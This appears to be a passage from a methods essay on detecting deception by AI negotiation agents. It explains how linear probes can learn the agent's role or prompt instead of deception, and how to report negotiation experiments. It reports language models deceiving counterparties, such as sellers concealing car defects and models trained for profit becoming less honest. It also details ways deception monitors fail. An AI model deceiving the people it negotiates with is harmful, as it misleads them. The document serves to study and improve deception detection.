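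Players in the same role can also hold different secrets. Liang and Xu used a language-model classifier to label what buyers disclosed about demand in their supply-chain experiment. An average of 4.0% of high-demand buyers' turns were labeled deceptive, compared with 1.4% for low-demand buyers. If both types took equally many turns, about 74% of the deceptive ones would come from high-demand buyers, so a probe could learn to detect demand instead of deception. The role that used more misleading tactics, according to the same classifier, differed between model providers. Liang and Xu caution that no human checked these labels.

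Swapping which side opens separates turn order from role, but it also changes the seller's opportunities to deceive. A seller that opens can leave a defect out of its description, while one that is asked about the defect directly has to disclose it, deny it or evade. Under the rule in *AgentDecept*, a misleading answer counts as deception, but the omission may not. Opening and responding sellers will therefore probably have different deception rates, even with equal numbers of runs.

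Blinding the judge means replacing "buyer" and "seller" with neutral names. Model names should also be removed, since *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists their visibility among the things that can influence a judge. But a message such as "I can let it go for $3.20" still reveals who is selling, and so does a private fact about a minimum price. Hiding the private facts would prevent the judge from recognising lies.

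A better check is to show the judge mirrored messages. In another transcript, a bread seller with a limit of $1.32 claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, an exaggeration of $0.98. The buyer's limit was $2.64, so the equivalent claim would be that it couldn't go above $1.66. If the judge consistently rates the seller's version less honest, it is biased against sellers. Human ratings of a sample from each role would show whether the bias affects ordinary messages too.

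Even an unbiased judge wouldn't make the labels balanced. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit in self-play, with roles and information conditions drawn equally often. They used two training methods, then tested the models in negotiations where each side knew only its own limit. With one method, sellers' honesty fell by 0.24 and buyers' honesty didn't change significantly. With the other, sellers' honesty fell by 0.43 and buyers' by 0.12.

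Comparing the roles properly requires enough deceptive messages from each. If 5% of buyer messages are deceptive, collecting 40 deceptive ones takes about 800 messages. If sellers wrote equally many messages, the same negotiations would produce about 320 deceptive seller messages, and the researcher would have to discard most of them to give both roles equal weight. Giving buyers stronger incentives to deceive would reduce the number of negotiations needed, but the buyers' messages would then come from a different situation, and a probe could learn to recognise that situation instead of deception.

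## Testing whether a deception probe has learned the role

The role-only rule reached an AUROC of 0.75 in the used-car example, but even a probe with a much higher score may not be detecting deception. Checking whether it is requires comparisons in which knowing the role doesn't help.

### Why a probe uses the role

To train a probe on negotiation messages, a researcher runs each message through the model together with the agent's brief and the earlier messages. At any given layer, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers. The researcher takes this list at the last token of the message, or averages over several tokens, and calls the result h. A linear probe then computes

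score = w·h + b,

which means that it multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. Logistic regression, the usual training method, chooses the weights so that messages labelled deceptive get high scores and messages labelled honest get low ones. It will use anything in the activations that differs between the two classes.

The role is probably easy to find in the activations at the end of a message, because they depend on the whole context, including a brief that says "you are selling this car". They can also reflect the message's length and how much conversation came before it, which reveals the turn number.

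The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes as its weights. In the used-car example, sellers wrote 40 of the 45 deceptive messages (89%) and 60 of the 155 honest ones (39%). Suppose that deceiving shifts the activations by a vector u, and that being the seller shifts them by a vector v. The weights are then

w = u + (0.89 − 0.39)·v = u + 0.50·v.

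If v is three times as long as u, the role contributes 1.5 times as much to the weights as deception does. Logistic regression can rely less on the role when deception is easy to detect, but it will still use the role if that improves its predictions. If the same fraction of each role's messages were deceptive, v would not contribute to the weights.

A probe can also learn to detect the instruction to deceive. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29–41% of the examples where the models were told to answer falsely, they answered correctly anyway. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe separated honest answers from successful lies with an AUROC of 1.000, and from these failed lies with an AUROC of 0.998. Kumar notes that the probe may detect an intention to deceive or merely the deceptive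 prompt. In either case, its score doesn't show whether a message contains a lie.

### *Among Us*: when the role nearly determines the label

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game of the same name. Five crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them undetected, and the players sometimes meet to vote someone out. Each player's system prompt specifies its role. GPT-4o-mini was also given the player's role, and rated every action for lying (factually false statements) and deception (any attempt to mislead for advantage).

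The main probe used activations at the last ten tokens from the middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-4. Its training data came from an existing set of contrasting honest and dishonest examples, not from the game. On the game data it scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

Both scores pool all players, so neither controls for role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe the deception label as very correlated with being an impostor, so a rule that uses only the player's role could score just as well. Suppose seven players, two of them impostors, take 100 actions each. If crewmates never deceive and impostors deceive in 95% of their actions, there are 190 deceptive actions and 510 honest ones, ten of them by impostors. The role-only rule ranks each deceptive action above the 500 crewmate actions and ties it with the ten honest impostor actions. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 505/510, or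 0.99. If impostors lie in two thirds of their actions and crewmates never lie, the same rule scores 0.94 for lying. These rates are assumptions, but they fit the finding that crewmates almost never lied while impostors sometimes told the truth.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into parts that are easier to interpret. The best feature scored 0.967 at distinguishing impostors from crewmates, so this score measures role detection.

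There is some evidence that the probe detects deception rather than the role. Its training data contained no games, so it can't have learned that impostors usually get the deceptive label. Another probe, trained on correct and incorrect answers to trivia questions with no system prompt, also did well on the game. But a probe with clean training data can still produce misleading results on confounded test data. If it reacts to a prompt about secretly eliminating the other players, for example, it will give impostors high scores whatever they write.

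The trivia questions also provide a test with the same prompt for both classes, and probes trained on the other datasets failed it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that they failed because a model fed a wrong answer isn't trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but probes that mainly detect differences between prompts would also fail.

A within-role test would compare impostors' lies with their true statements. Both should come from similar stages of the game, because impostors may behave honestly at first to gain trust and lie only after a killing. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report no such comparison. They acknowledge that their probes may simply detect words associated with the roles, and they propose games that separate deception from role as future work.

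### *The Point of No Return*: two replies from the same state

*The Point of No Return*, the source of the pickup-truck example, describes a way to make role and turn identical in the honest and deceptive classes. Its five tasks are a card-bluffing game, maze guidance, investment advice, used-car sales and a job-offer negotiation. In each task, the researchers froze the situation and sampled several replies from the same model, without instructing it to deceive. In the car task, for instance, the frozen state includes the seller's brief, the conversation so far and the buyer's question about an oil leak. If the sample contained both honest and deceptive replies, they kept one of each.

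Both replies in a pair have the same role, turn, history and secret, so a classifier that uses only this information must give both the same score. Its scores therefore have the same distribution in both classes, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Same-state sampling also balances things a researcher might not think to match, such as how serious the defect is or how suspicious the buyer sounds.

The replies can still differ in ways unrelated to deception. Admitting an oil leak may take more words than denying one, so a probe could rely on length. The seller in the car task also outputs the code "DISCLOSE_ISSUE" or "CONCEAL_ISSUE" before its message. A probe that reads the message with this code still in the context could detect the code instead of deception.

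The published classifiers have a different task from telling honest messages from deceptive ones. They predict the sentence at which a model's reasoning commits it to deceiving. The researchers fixed the reasoning up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and measured how many ended in deception. A sentence counts as a commitment point if it raises that share by more than 30 percentage points. The classifiers trained on four tasks and were tested on the fifth, with these results for four models:

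| Information available to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words in the current sentence or in the reasoning so far | 0.470–0.544 |
| Final-layer activations | 0.645–0.714 |
| Attention patterns (which earlier text the model draws on) | 0.641–0.729 |
| Attention patterns and compressed activations | 0.701–0.755 |

These scores are much lower than the 0.99 in *Among Us*, but we can't attribute the difference to better control of the role, because finding a commitment point is a different problem. The potential deceiver is a guide in one task and a seller or job candidate in others, so the transfer between tasks suggests that the signal isn't specific to one role. Position in the reasoning could still explain part of it, because the first commitment point came 57–67% of the way through on average and none of the feature sets isolates position.

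Dropping states that always produce the same behaviour has a cost. Suppose a researcher samples ten replies per state, and the model deceives with probability p. The chance of getting at least one reply of each kind is

1 − p^10 − (1 − p)^10.

This probability is 99.8% for p = 0.5, 40% for p = 0.05 or 0.95, and under 10% for p = 0.01 or 0.99. The remaining data therefore come mostly from situations where the model's behavior varies between runs. A probe that works on these data may fail on a seller that conceals a particular defect every time, which is arguably the more worrying case.

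The selection also affects the roles differently. If buyers deceive with probability 0.05 in every state and sellers with probability 0.40, ten replies per state will yield a pair of one honest and one deceptive reply in 40% of buyer states but 99% of seller states. With equal numbers of buyer and seller states, only 29% of the pairs would come from buyers. Each role would still have equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies, but the results would mostly describe sellers.

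The paired data has equal class sizes, so it doesn't reflect how often each role deceives and can't be used to estimate what fraction of a probe's alarms would be false in ordinary use. A researcher should keep the discarded states, count them by role, and test the finished probe on them separately.

### Stress tests that reverse the shortcut

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that several earlier probes do much worse when both classes have the same prompt. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models each answer 1,486 factual questions twice, truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as a persona such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, for a total of 8,916 answers. A persona's answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable for the reason Smith and colleagues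 gave about models playing a character.

In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. The prompt then predicts the label perfectly, just as the role would if sellers always deceived and buyers never did. In the second test, both answers follow the persona prompt. Three confounder tests then make the truth go against a possible shortcut:

- **Likelihood:** a series of rounds rewards wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
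- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The wrong answer has them, while the correct answer has round ones.

A probe that follows the truth should score close to 1 on all of these, and one that follows the shortcut should score close to 0. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama. It has nine rows for eight earlier probes because one appears in two versions.

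| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
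| Stories with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

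Every earlier probe scores below 0.5 on at least one confounder test. The "Did you lie?" probe scores 0.901 when each answer has its own prompt, but 0.328 when both answers follow the persona prompt. The drop is probably not due to unnatural text, even though the model would not normally give the true answers after that prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant prompt, which also makes half of them unnatural, the probe scored 0.991.

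The probe trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt is almost unaffected by the change of prompt, which is encouraging for same-state sampling. However, it scores 0.032 on the compliance test. In its training data, honest replies repeat information from the prompt and dishonest ones contradict it, so the probe may have learned to detect agreement with the prompt. Using identical prompts prevents a probe from inferring the label from the prompt alone, but it can still infer the label from how the reply relates to the prompt.

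Von Klinski and colleagues propose adding training examples in which relying on the shortcuts gives the wrong label. For example, the system prompt might say "always answer with No" before a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled deceptive. The honest answer disobeys the instruction and is very unlikely, so neither obedience nor likelihood predicts honesty. The researchers train the new probe on these examples and on ordinary true and false statements. Leaving out the one topic that the earlier statement probes lacked made almost no difference, which suggests that the forced-answer examples account for the improvement.

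The perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove those shortcuts. The persona results are better evidence that the remedy works. They are weaker for Gemma 3, where the new probe averages 0.900 with the shared prompt and scores only 0.693 for the persona of a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt does better on that model, averaging 0.934.

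Passing the confounder tests isn't enough either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Some other shortcut must be responsible for the low score, but von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

### A test procedure for negotiation probes

The first step is to keep all messages from a negotiation in the same data split. If each negotiation has ten messages and the researcher randomly assigns 80% of all messages to training, the chance that a test message has no other message from its negotiation in the training data is less than one in a million. The probe could then use details such as the car or the asking price to match a test message to the agent that lied in that negotiation. Negotiations that reuse a brief should also stay together, as should both replies from a same-state pair. Golechha and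 Garriga-Alonso used an 80/20 split but don't say whether they kept games together, which matters for the probes they trained on game data. Grouping prevents this kind of memorisation, but the probe could still rely on role, because nearly every test negotiation has the same two roles as the training data.

Next, the researcher should train a classifier that receives only the role, turn number and message length. The classifier should allow for combinations of these features, since sellers' opening messages may be especially deceptive. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, a study of secret collusion between agents, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found that surface features, including speaking position, were nearly enough to separate colluders from ordinary agents (AUROC 0.883).

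If the probe does no better than this baseline on the same test negotiations, its score is no evidence that it detects deception, though it still may, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. If the probe does much better, it must use something the baseline doesn't, but that could be an instruction in the brief rather than deception. Kumar's text-only baseline scored below 0.5 for the two largest models, which exaggerated the probe's lead. A fairer comparison would treat such a baseline as scoring 0.5.

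#### Scoring within each role and turn

The overall AUROC includes pairs of messages from different roles. In the used-car example, only 2,875 of the 6,975 pairs come from the same role. Suppose a probe ranks messages correctly 60% of the time within each role, but gives every seller message a higher score than any buyer message:

| Deceptive message | Honest message | Pairs | Deceptive message scores higher |
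|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Seller | 2,400 | 60% |
| Buyer | Buyer | 475 | 60% |
| Seller | Buyer | 3,800 | 100% |
| Buyer | Seller | 300 | 0% |

The overall AUROC is (1,440 + 285 + 3,800)/6,975 = 0.79, even though the probe is only slightly better than guessing within either role. Calculating the AUROC separately for each role shows this, and calculating it for each combination of role and turn also prevents turn order from inflating the score.

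Small groups make this test imprecise. With an AUROC of 0.60, the standard error is about 0.06 for the sellers' 40 deceptive and 60 honest messages, and about 0.14 for the buyers' 5 deceptive and 95 honest messages. Messages from the same negotiation aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Splitting the messages by turn makes the groups even smaller.

A good within-role score also doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as differences between the secrets in the sellers' briefs. Same-state pairs provide a stricter test, in which the researcher counts how often the deceptive reply gets the higher score. A probe that responds only to the brief will do no better than chance.

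#### Training on one role and testing on the other

If all the training messages come from sellers, the role can't help predict the label. Testing the probe on buyers then shows whether it has learned something that applies to both roles. The researcher should also train on buyers and test on sellers, with the turns balanced in both sets. Good results in both directions are fairly strong evidence against a role shortcut, but they could also come from another shortcut that works in both roles. For example, if deceptive messages are longer in both roles, a probe that detects length will transfer well.

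A poor result is harder to interpret because sellers mostly lie about the car and buyers about their budget, and the model may represent these lies differently. Kumar found large failures of this kind between datasets. With the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed false answers scored 1.00 on new examples of the same type, 0.46 on role-play deception and 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Retraining the probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset didn't help on average. The test would be clearer if both roles told the same kind of lie, such as a false claim about their price limit.

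AUROC computed within each role also can't show whether one alarm threshold works for both. If being a buyer lowers every score by the same amount, the buyers' ranking and AUROC don't change, but a threshold chosen on sellers could miss every deceptive buyer. The researcher should therefore apply one threshold to both roles and report how often the probe flags honest and deceptive messages in each.

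#### Reversing the role

The stress tests also suggest building a test set with only honest sellers and deceptive buyers. The role-only rule would score 0 on this set. A probe that relies mainly on the role should score well below 0.5, while one that detects deception in both roles should score well above it. An intermediate score could mean the probe uses both signals or doesn't work well on buyers. The within-role scores help distinguish these explanations.

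The same kind of example can improve the training data. The researcher could place both an honest and a deceptive reply after the same seller's brief, do the same for buyers, and train on equal numbers of all four combinations. The role would then no longer predict the label. The model wouldn't normally write some of these replies, so the final test should still use messages that agents produced in real negotiations.

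## Reporting who opened, who played which role and what was lost

A balanced schedule rarely produces perfectly balanced data, because some sessions break off, some negotiations fail and researchers exclude others. Zhu and colleagues had this problem when business-school students negotiated against GPT-5 for PieArena. They published enough counts for readers to reconstruct much of what happened, so their experiments are a good guide to what a report should contain.

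### Students against GPT-5

In the Main Street scenario, students always played the seller of a small property and GPT-5 the buyer, and they negotiated only the price. Zhu and colleagues randomised who sent the first message and whether GPT-5 ran in base mode or in pro mode, which adds private prompts for tracking the negotiation and planning the next move. In Hire Talent, a recruiter and a candidate negotiated seven terms of a job offer. GPT-5 always ran in pro mode, and the researchers randomised both the student's role and who sent the first message.

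| Cell | Completed sessions | Main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Main Street, pro mode, GPT-5 opens | 23 | 17 |
| Main Street, pro mode, student opens | 18 | 17 |
| Main Street, base mode, GPT-5 opens | 27 | 17 |
| Main Street, base mode, student opens | 21 | 17 |
| Hire Talent, student recruits, GPT-5 opens | 17 | 10 |
| Hire Talent, student recruits and opens | 12 | 10 |
| Hire Talent, student is candidate, GPT-5 opens | 12 | 10 |
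| Hire Talent, student is candidate and opens | 14 | 10 |

Zhu and colleagues balanced each experiment by randomly drawing the same number of deals from every cell. Main Street went from 89 sessions to 68, losing seven failed negotiations and 14 deals. Hire Talent went from 55 to 40, losing four failed negotiations and 11 deals. They don't report which cells the failures came from or how many sessions they had already removed when cleaning the data.

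Students got 39.7% of the surplus in Main Street (95% interval 35.5% to 44.2%). In Hire Talent they got 53.8% (44.5% to 62.9%), so neither side was clearly ahead.

There are no published results broken down by who opened, or by the student's role in Hire Talent. In Main Street, each side opened 34 of the 68 deals. Judging by the width of the published interval, the difference between these two groups of deals would have a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. The f of −0.04 from the single-price tournament between models corresponds to a difference of 8 points, so comparing the deals by opener would have been imprecise but informative.

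### What a fixed role leaves open

GPT-5's lead in Main Street could come from better negotiating, a disadvantage to sellers, or both, though Zhu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the model's ability to claim value. In the notation of the earlier formula, with the opener balanced, the students' expected share is 0.5 + a + r, where a is their advantage over GPT-5 and r is the effect of selling. The result gives only the sum a + r, which is about −0.10.

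A role effect this large is plausible. In Service Quote, the single-price scenario in the model tournament, a homeowner haggles with a contractor. The published estimate for base mode implies that the favoured role gets about 62% of the surplus when two equally skilled models negotiate. GPT-5 got 60.3% against the students. The scenarios have different briefs, so the estimate doesn't establish that Main Street favours buyers, but a role effect of similar size could explain GPT-5's whole lead.

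The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that GPT-5 did better as a buyer than these students did as sellers. It also allows a fair comparison of base mode with pro mode, because GPT-5 had the same role in both. Having half of the students play the buyer would separate a from r. An easier check would be to have GPT-5 play both sides of Main Street, although the role might affect students differently.

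Hire Talent doesn't have this problem, but the difference between the two experiments doesn't measure the role effect. Hire Talent also had more issues to negotiate, was a take-home assignment, and involved students who had just been trained in multi-issue negotiation.

### Weighting cells instead of discarding runs

Cutting every cell to the same size is simple and lets researchers use ordinary unweighted tests. They can instead keep all the runs, average each cell, and weight the four means equally.

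Suppose models A and B have 30 deals in which A sells and opens, 20 in which A sells and B opens, 20 in which A buys and opens, and 10 in which A buys and B opens. A's mean shares are 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40. Pooling all 80 deals gives

(30 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.50 + 10 × 0.40)/80 = 0.525,

which makes A look slightly better. Weighting the cells equally gives 0.50. The difference comes entirely from A having more deals in its best seat.

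If shares have the same standard deviation s in every cell, the variance of the equally weighted average is

(s²/16) × (1/30 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 1/10) = s²/68.6.

The average is therefore as precise as an average of about 69 perfectly balanced deals. Cutting every cell to ten leaves 40 deals and makes the standard error 31% larger. It also makes the result depend on which deals the program draws. With s = 0.25, the draw alone typically moves the average by about 0.026.

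With equal weighting, the PieArena data would have been equivalent to about 80 balanced deals in Main Street instead of 68, and about 49 in Hire Talent instead of 40, though the exact figures depend on which cells the failures came from. The imbalance was small, with students playing recruiter in 29 of the 55 Hire Talent sessions. The tournament estimates imply that playing recruiter raises a model's share by about 0.08, so the uneven roles would have biased the students' average by only 0.004, compared with a standard error of about 0.047.

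Weighting cells equally gives an imprecise average when one cell is nearly empty. If the last cell in the example had two deals instead of ten, the average would be only as precise as one from 25 balanced deals, and those two deals would account for 79% of its variance. A regression with one opener effect and one role effect would be as precise as about 47 balanced deals, because it uses the other three cells to help estimate the fourth. However, it assumes that opening helps sellers and buyers equally, and two deals are too few to test that.

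### Failed negotiations change the comparison

A surplus share exists only if there is a deal, so the average share can change when the mix of deals changes. Suppose half of the runs have a wide range of acceptable prices and half have a narrow one. A gets 0.60 of the surplus in wide-range deals and 0.40 in narrow-range deals, regardless of who opens. If every run ends in a deal when A opens, A's average is 0.50. If all the narrow-range runs end without a deal when B opens, A's average over the remaining deals is 0.60.

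Opening therefore seems to reduce A's share by 0.10, even though it has no effect on the split in either kind of run. With failures counted as zero surplus, A averages 0.50 when it opens and 0.30 when B does. It's best to report the agreement rate, the mean share among deals, and the mean payoff with failures counted as zero.

Counting runs without a deal as zero can change a ranking. In Zhu and colleagues' multi-issue scenarios with pro mode, ERNIE-4.5 got 53.1% of the surplus when it reached a deal and Claude Opus 4.5 got 50.8%. But ERNIE reached a deal in only 76.0% of runs, compared with 93.1% for Claude. Multiplying each share by the agreement rate gives 40% for ERNIE and 47% for Claude.

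*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar reversal. In its conflict tests, a teammate pushes for a deal that favours its own side. Agents that held firm reached a deal in 76% of runs, and those deals earned 90% of the best possible joint points. Deals made after an agent gave in earned 93%, so the two approaches look almost equally good if failures are left out. Holding firm earns about 68% when failures count as zero.

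Tough bargaining doesn't always reduce agreement, though. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which analyses a large competition between AI agents, found that agents with more dominant prompts got better terms, but their rate of reaching deals did not differ significantly. Experimenters have to measure the effect on agreement because they can't infer it from the shares.

The missing failures also matter in Main Street. Among deals, GPT-5's average surplus was $124,824 in pro mode and $116,279 in base mode. If all seven failures had happened in pro mode, its average per completed session in that mode would have been about $103,500, below base mode's. If they had all happened in base mode, base mode's average would have been about $99,300. The published counts allow either case. Failures couldn't have reversed GPT-5's lead over the students, because a failed sale gives both sides zero.

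In Hire Talent, the failures to reach a deal were probably spread unevenly across cells. If Zhu and colleagues kept as many deals as balance allowed, at least one cell had exactly ten deals. That cell must have had either two failures in 12 sessions or four in 14, so its agreement rate was at most 83%, compared with 93% overall. With so few sessions, this difference could easily be chance, but the report should still give the rate for each cell.

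Deals that leave one side worse off than no deal should be reported separately. Liang and Xu excluded 138 of them from their analysis of shares, because a share makes little sense when one side loses money. Judging from the published rates, this analysis kept all 720 runs by flagship models but only 563 of the 720 by baseline models, so it leaves out many of the weaker models' worst results. An average payoff in dollars can include these deals as negative amounts.

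Failing to reach a deal is sometimes the correct outcome. Zhu and colleagues screened models with a land sale in which no agreement could satisfy both sides, and kept only the models that walked away in all six runs. Results from such scenarios shouldn't be averaged with results from scenarios where a deal is possible.

### A reporting table

The table below shows how the earlier example could look in a full report. The researcher planned 30 runs per cell. Surplus per run is a fraction of the available surplus, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

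| Cell | Planned | Excluded | Completed | Deals | A's share of deals, mean (SD) | A's surplus per run | B's surplus per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sells and opens | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 (100%) | 0.60 (0.25) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A sells, B opens | 30 | 2 timeouts | 28 | 20 (71%) | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A buys and opens | 30 | 1 timeout | 29 | 20 (69%) | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
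| A buys, B opens | 30 | 1 timeout, 1 role mix-up | 28 | 10 (36%) | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.14 | 0.21 |

When A sells and opens, every run ends in a deal, but when B does, only 10 of 28 runs do. This difference is hidden if only deals are counted, because each model then gets 0.60 when it sells and opens. With the cells weighted equally, A earns 0.36 per run and B earns 0.33. We can't tell from this whether B demands too much as a seller or A refuses reasonable offers as a buyer. Runs against other models would help answer that.

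A second table should give the estimated effects. These use the equally weighted cell means for deals and treat the runs as independent.

| Effect on share | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's advantage (a) | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Opening (f) | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Selling (r) | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

The intervals for the seat effects include zero. If only the cell means were reported, a reader could easily take the 0.20 gap between A's best and worst seats as an established result.

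Reports should give specific reasons for excluding sessions, because "no deal" can cover several events. In PieArena's sessions with students, one side proposed final terms and the other had to confirm them. If the terms didn't match the other side's understanding, the session ended without a deal. This failure differs from running out of rounds or walking away, and it may happen more often with complicated contracts.

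If the researcher also trains a deception probe, the report needs label counts for each seat. Suppose the researcher has 150 labelled messages from each:

| Author of the message | Deceptive | Honest | Negotiations with a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller that opened | 60 | 90 | 22 |
| Seller that responded | 30 | 120 | 15 |
| Buyer that opened | 12 | 138 | 7 |
| Buyer that responded | 6 | 144 | 3 |

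These counts give an AUROC of 0.75 for a rule that uses only the author's seat, and a probe has to beat that score. All the deceptive buyer messages come from at most ten negotiations (last column), so any result for buyers will be imprecise.

The counts should also be given separately for each scenario. A judge model found 0.06 lies per message from o4-mini-high in PieArena's multi-issue scenarios, but 0.47 in Service Quote. A probe trained on both could learn to recognise haggling over a price instead of lying. Zhu and colleagues publish lie rates by model and type of scenario, but not by role or opener.

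### Why "order was randomised" isn't enough

Readers need to know how many sessions of each kind were analysed, as well as whether assignment was random. In Main Street, GPT-5 opened 50 completed sessions and students opened 39. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time, so it's no reason to doubt the randomisation. But a reader told only that the sessions were randomised can't check this, or find out whether more sessions failed under one opener than the other.

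The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a guideline for reporting randomised medical trials, has a 30-item checklist and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial. One item covers the numbers of participants in each group who were assigned to it, received the intended treatment and entered the main analysis. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that participants excluded after assignment are unlikely to be representative of everyone in the study. Negotiations that fail or time out are probably also unrepresentative of all the negotiations in an experiment.

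A negotiation report should also state whether the opener had to name the first price.

### Intervals for runs that share models and scenarios

Runs between the same two models in the same scenario aren't fully independent, because they share the models' habits and the scenario's payoffs. If each group has m runs, and any two runs in a group have a correlation of c, the variance of the overall average is

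1 + (m − 1)c

times what it would be for independent runs. With 12 runs per pair and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so the standard error is 45% larger. For an opener effect, the correction can go the other way. Each pair has runs with both openers, so whatever those runs have in common cancels out of the comparison.

Clustered standard errors account for correlation between runs in the same group by treating each group as a unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out the method for language-model evaluations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that implements it, cites that paper for the finding that clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. If they are three times as large, 900 runs give only as much precision as 100 independent runs.

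The choice of cluster matters too. When Zhu and colleagues estimated how lying relates to surplus share, they clustered 3,270 runs into 156 ordered pairings. This treats model A selling to model B and B selling to A as unrelated, although both involve the same two models. Clustering by the 78 unordered pairs would be safer, though A's results against B and against C would still be related because A is in both.

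For the leaderboard, Zhu and colleagues checked their intervals by repeatedly resampling runs within each ordered pairing, scenario and mode. This preserves the balance of the schedule and measures how much the results would vary if the same models repeated the same scenarios, but not how much they would vary in new ones.

Results can vary much more between scenarios than the combined interval suggests. In base mode, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated skill corresponds to 66% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash in Hire Talent, 51% in a scenario about licensing an invention, and 42% in Service Quote, yet the interval for all three combined is only 47% to 51%. With just three scenarios, no statistical method can give a reliable interval for negotiations in general, so a report should include each scenario's result alongside the combined one.
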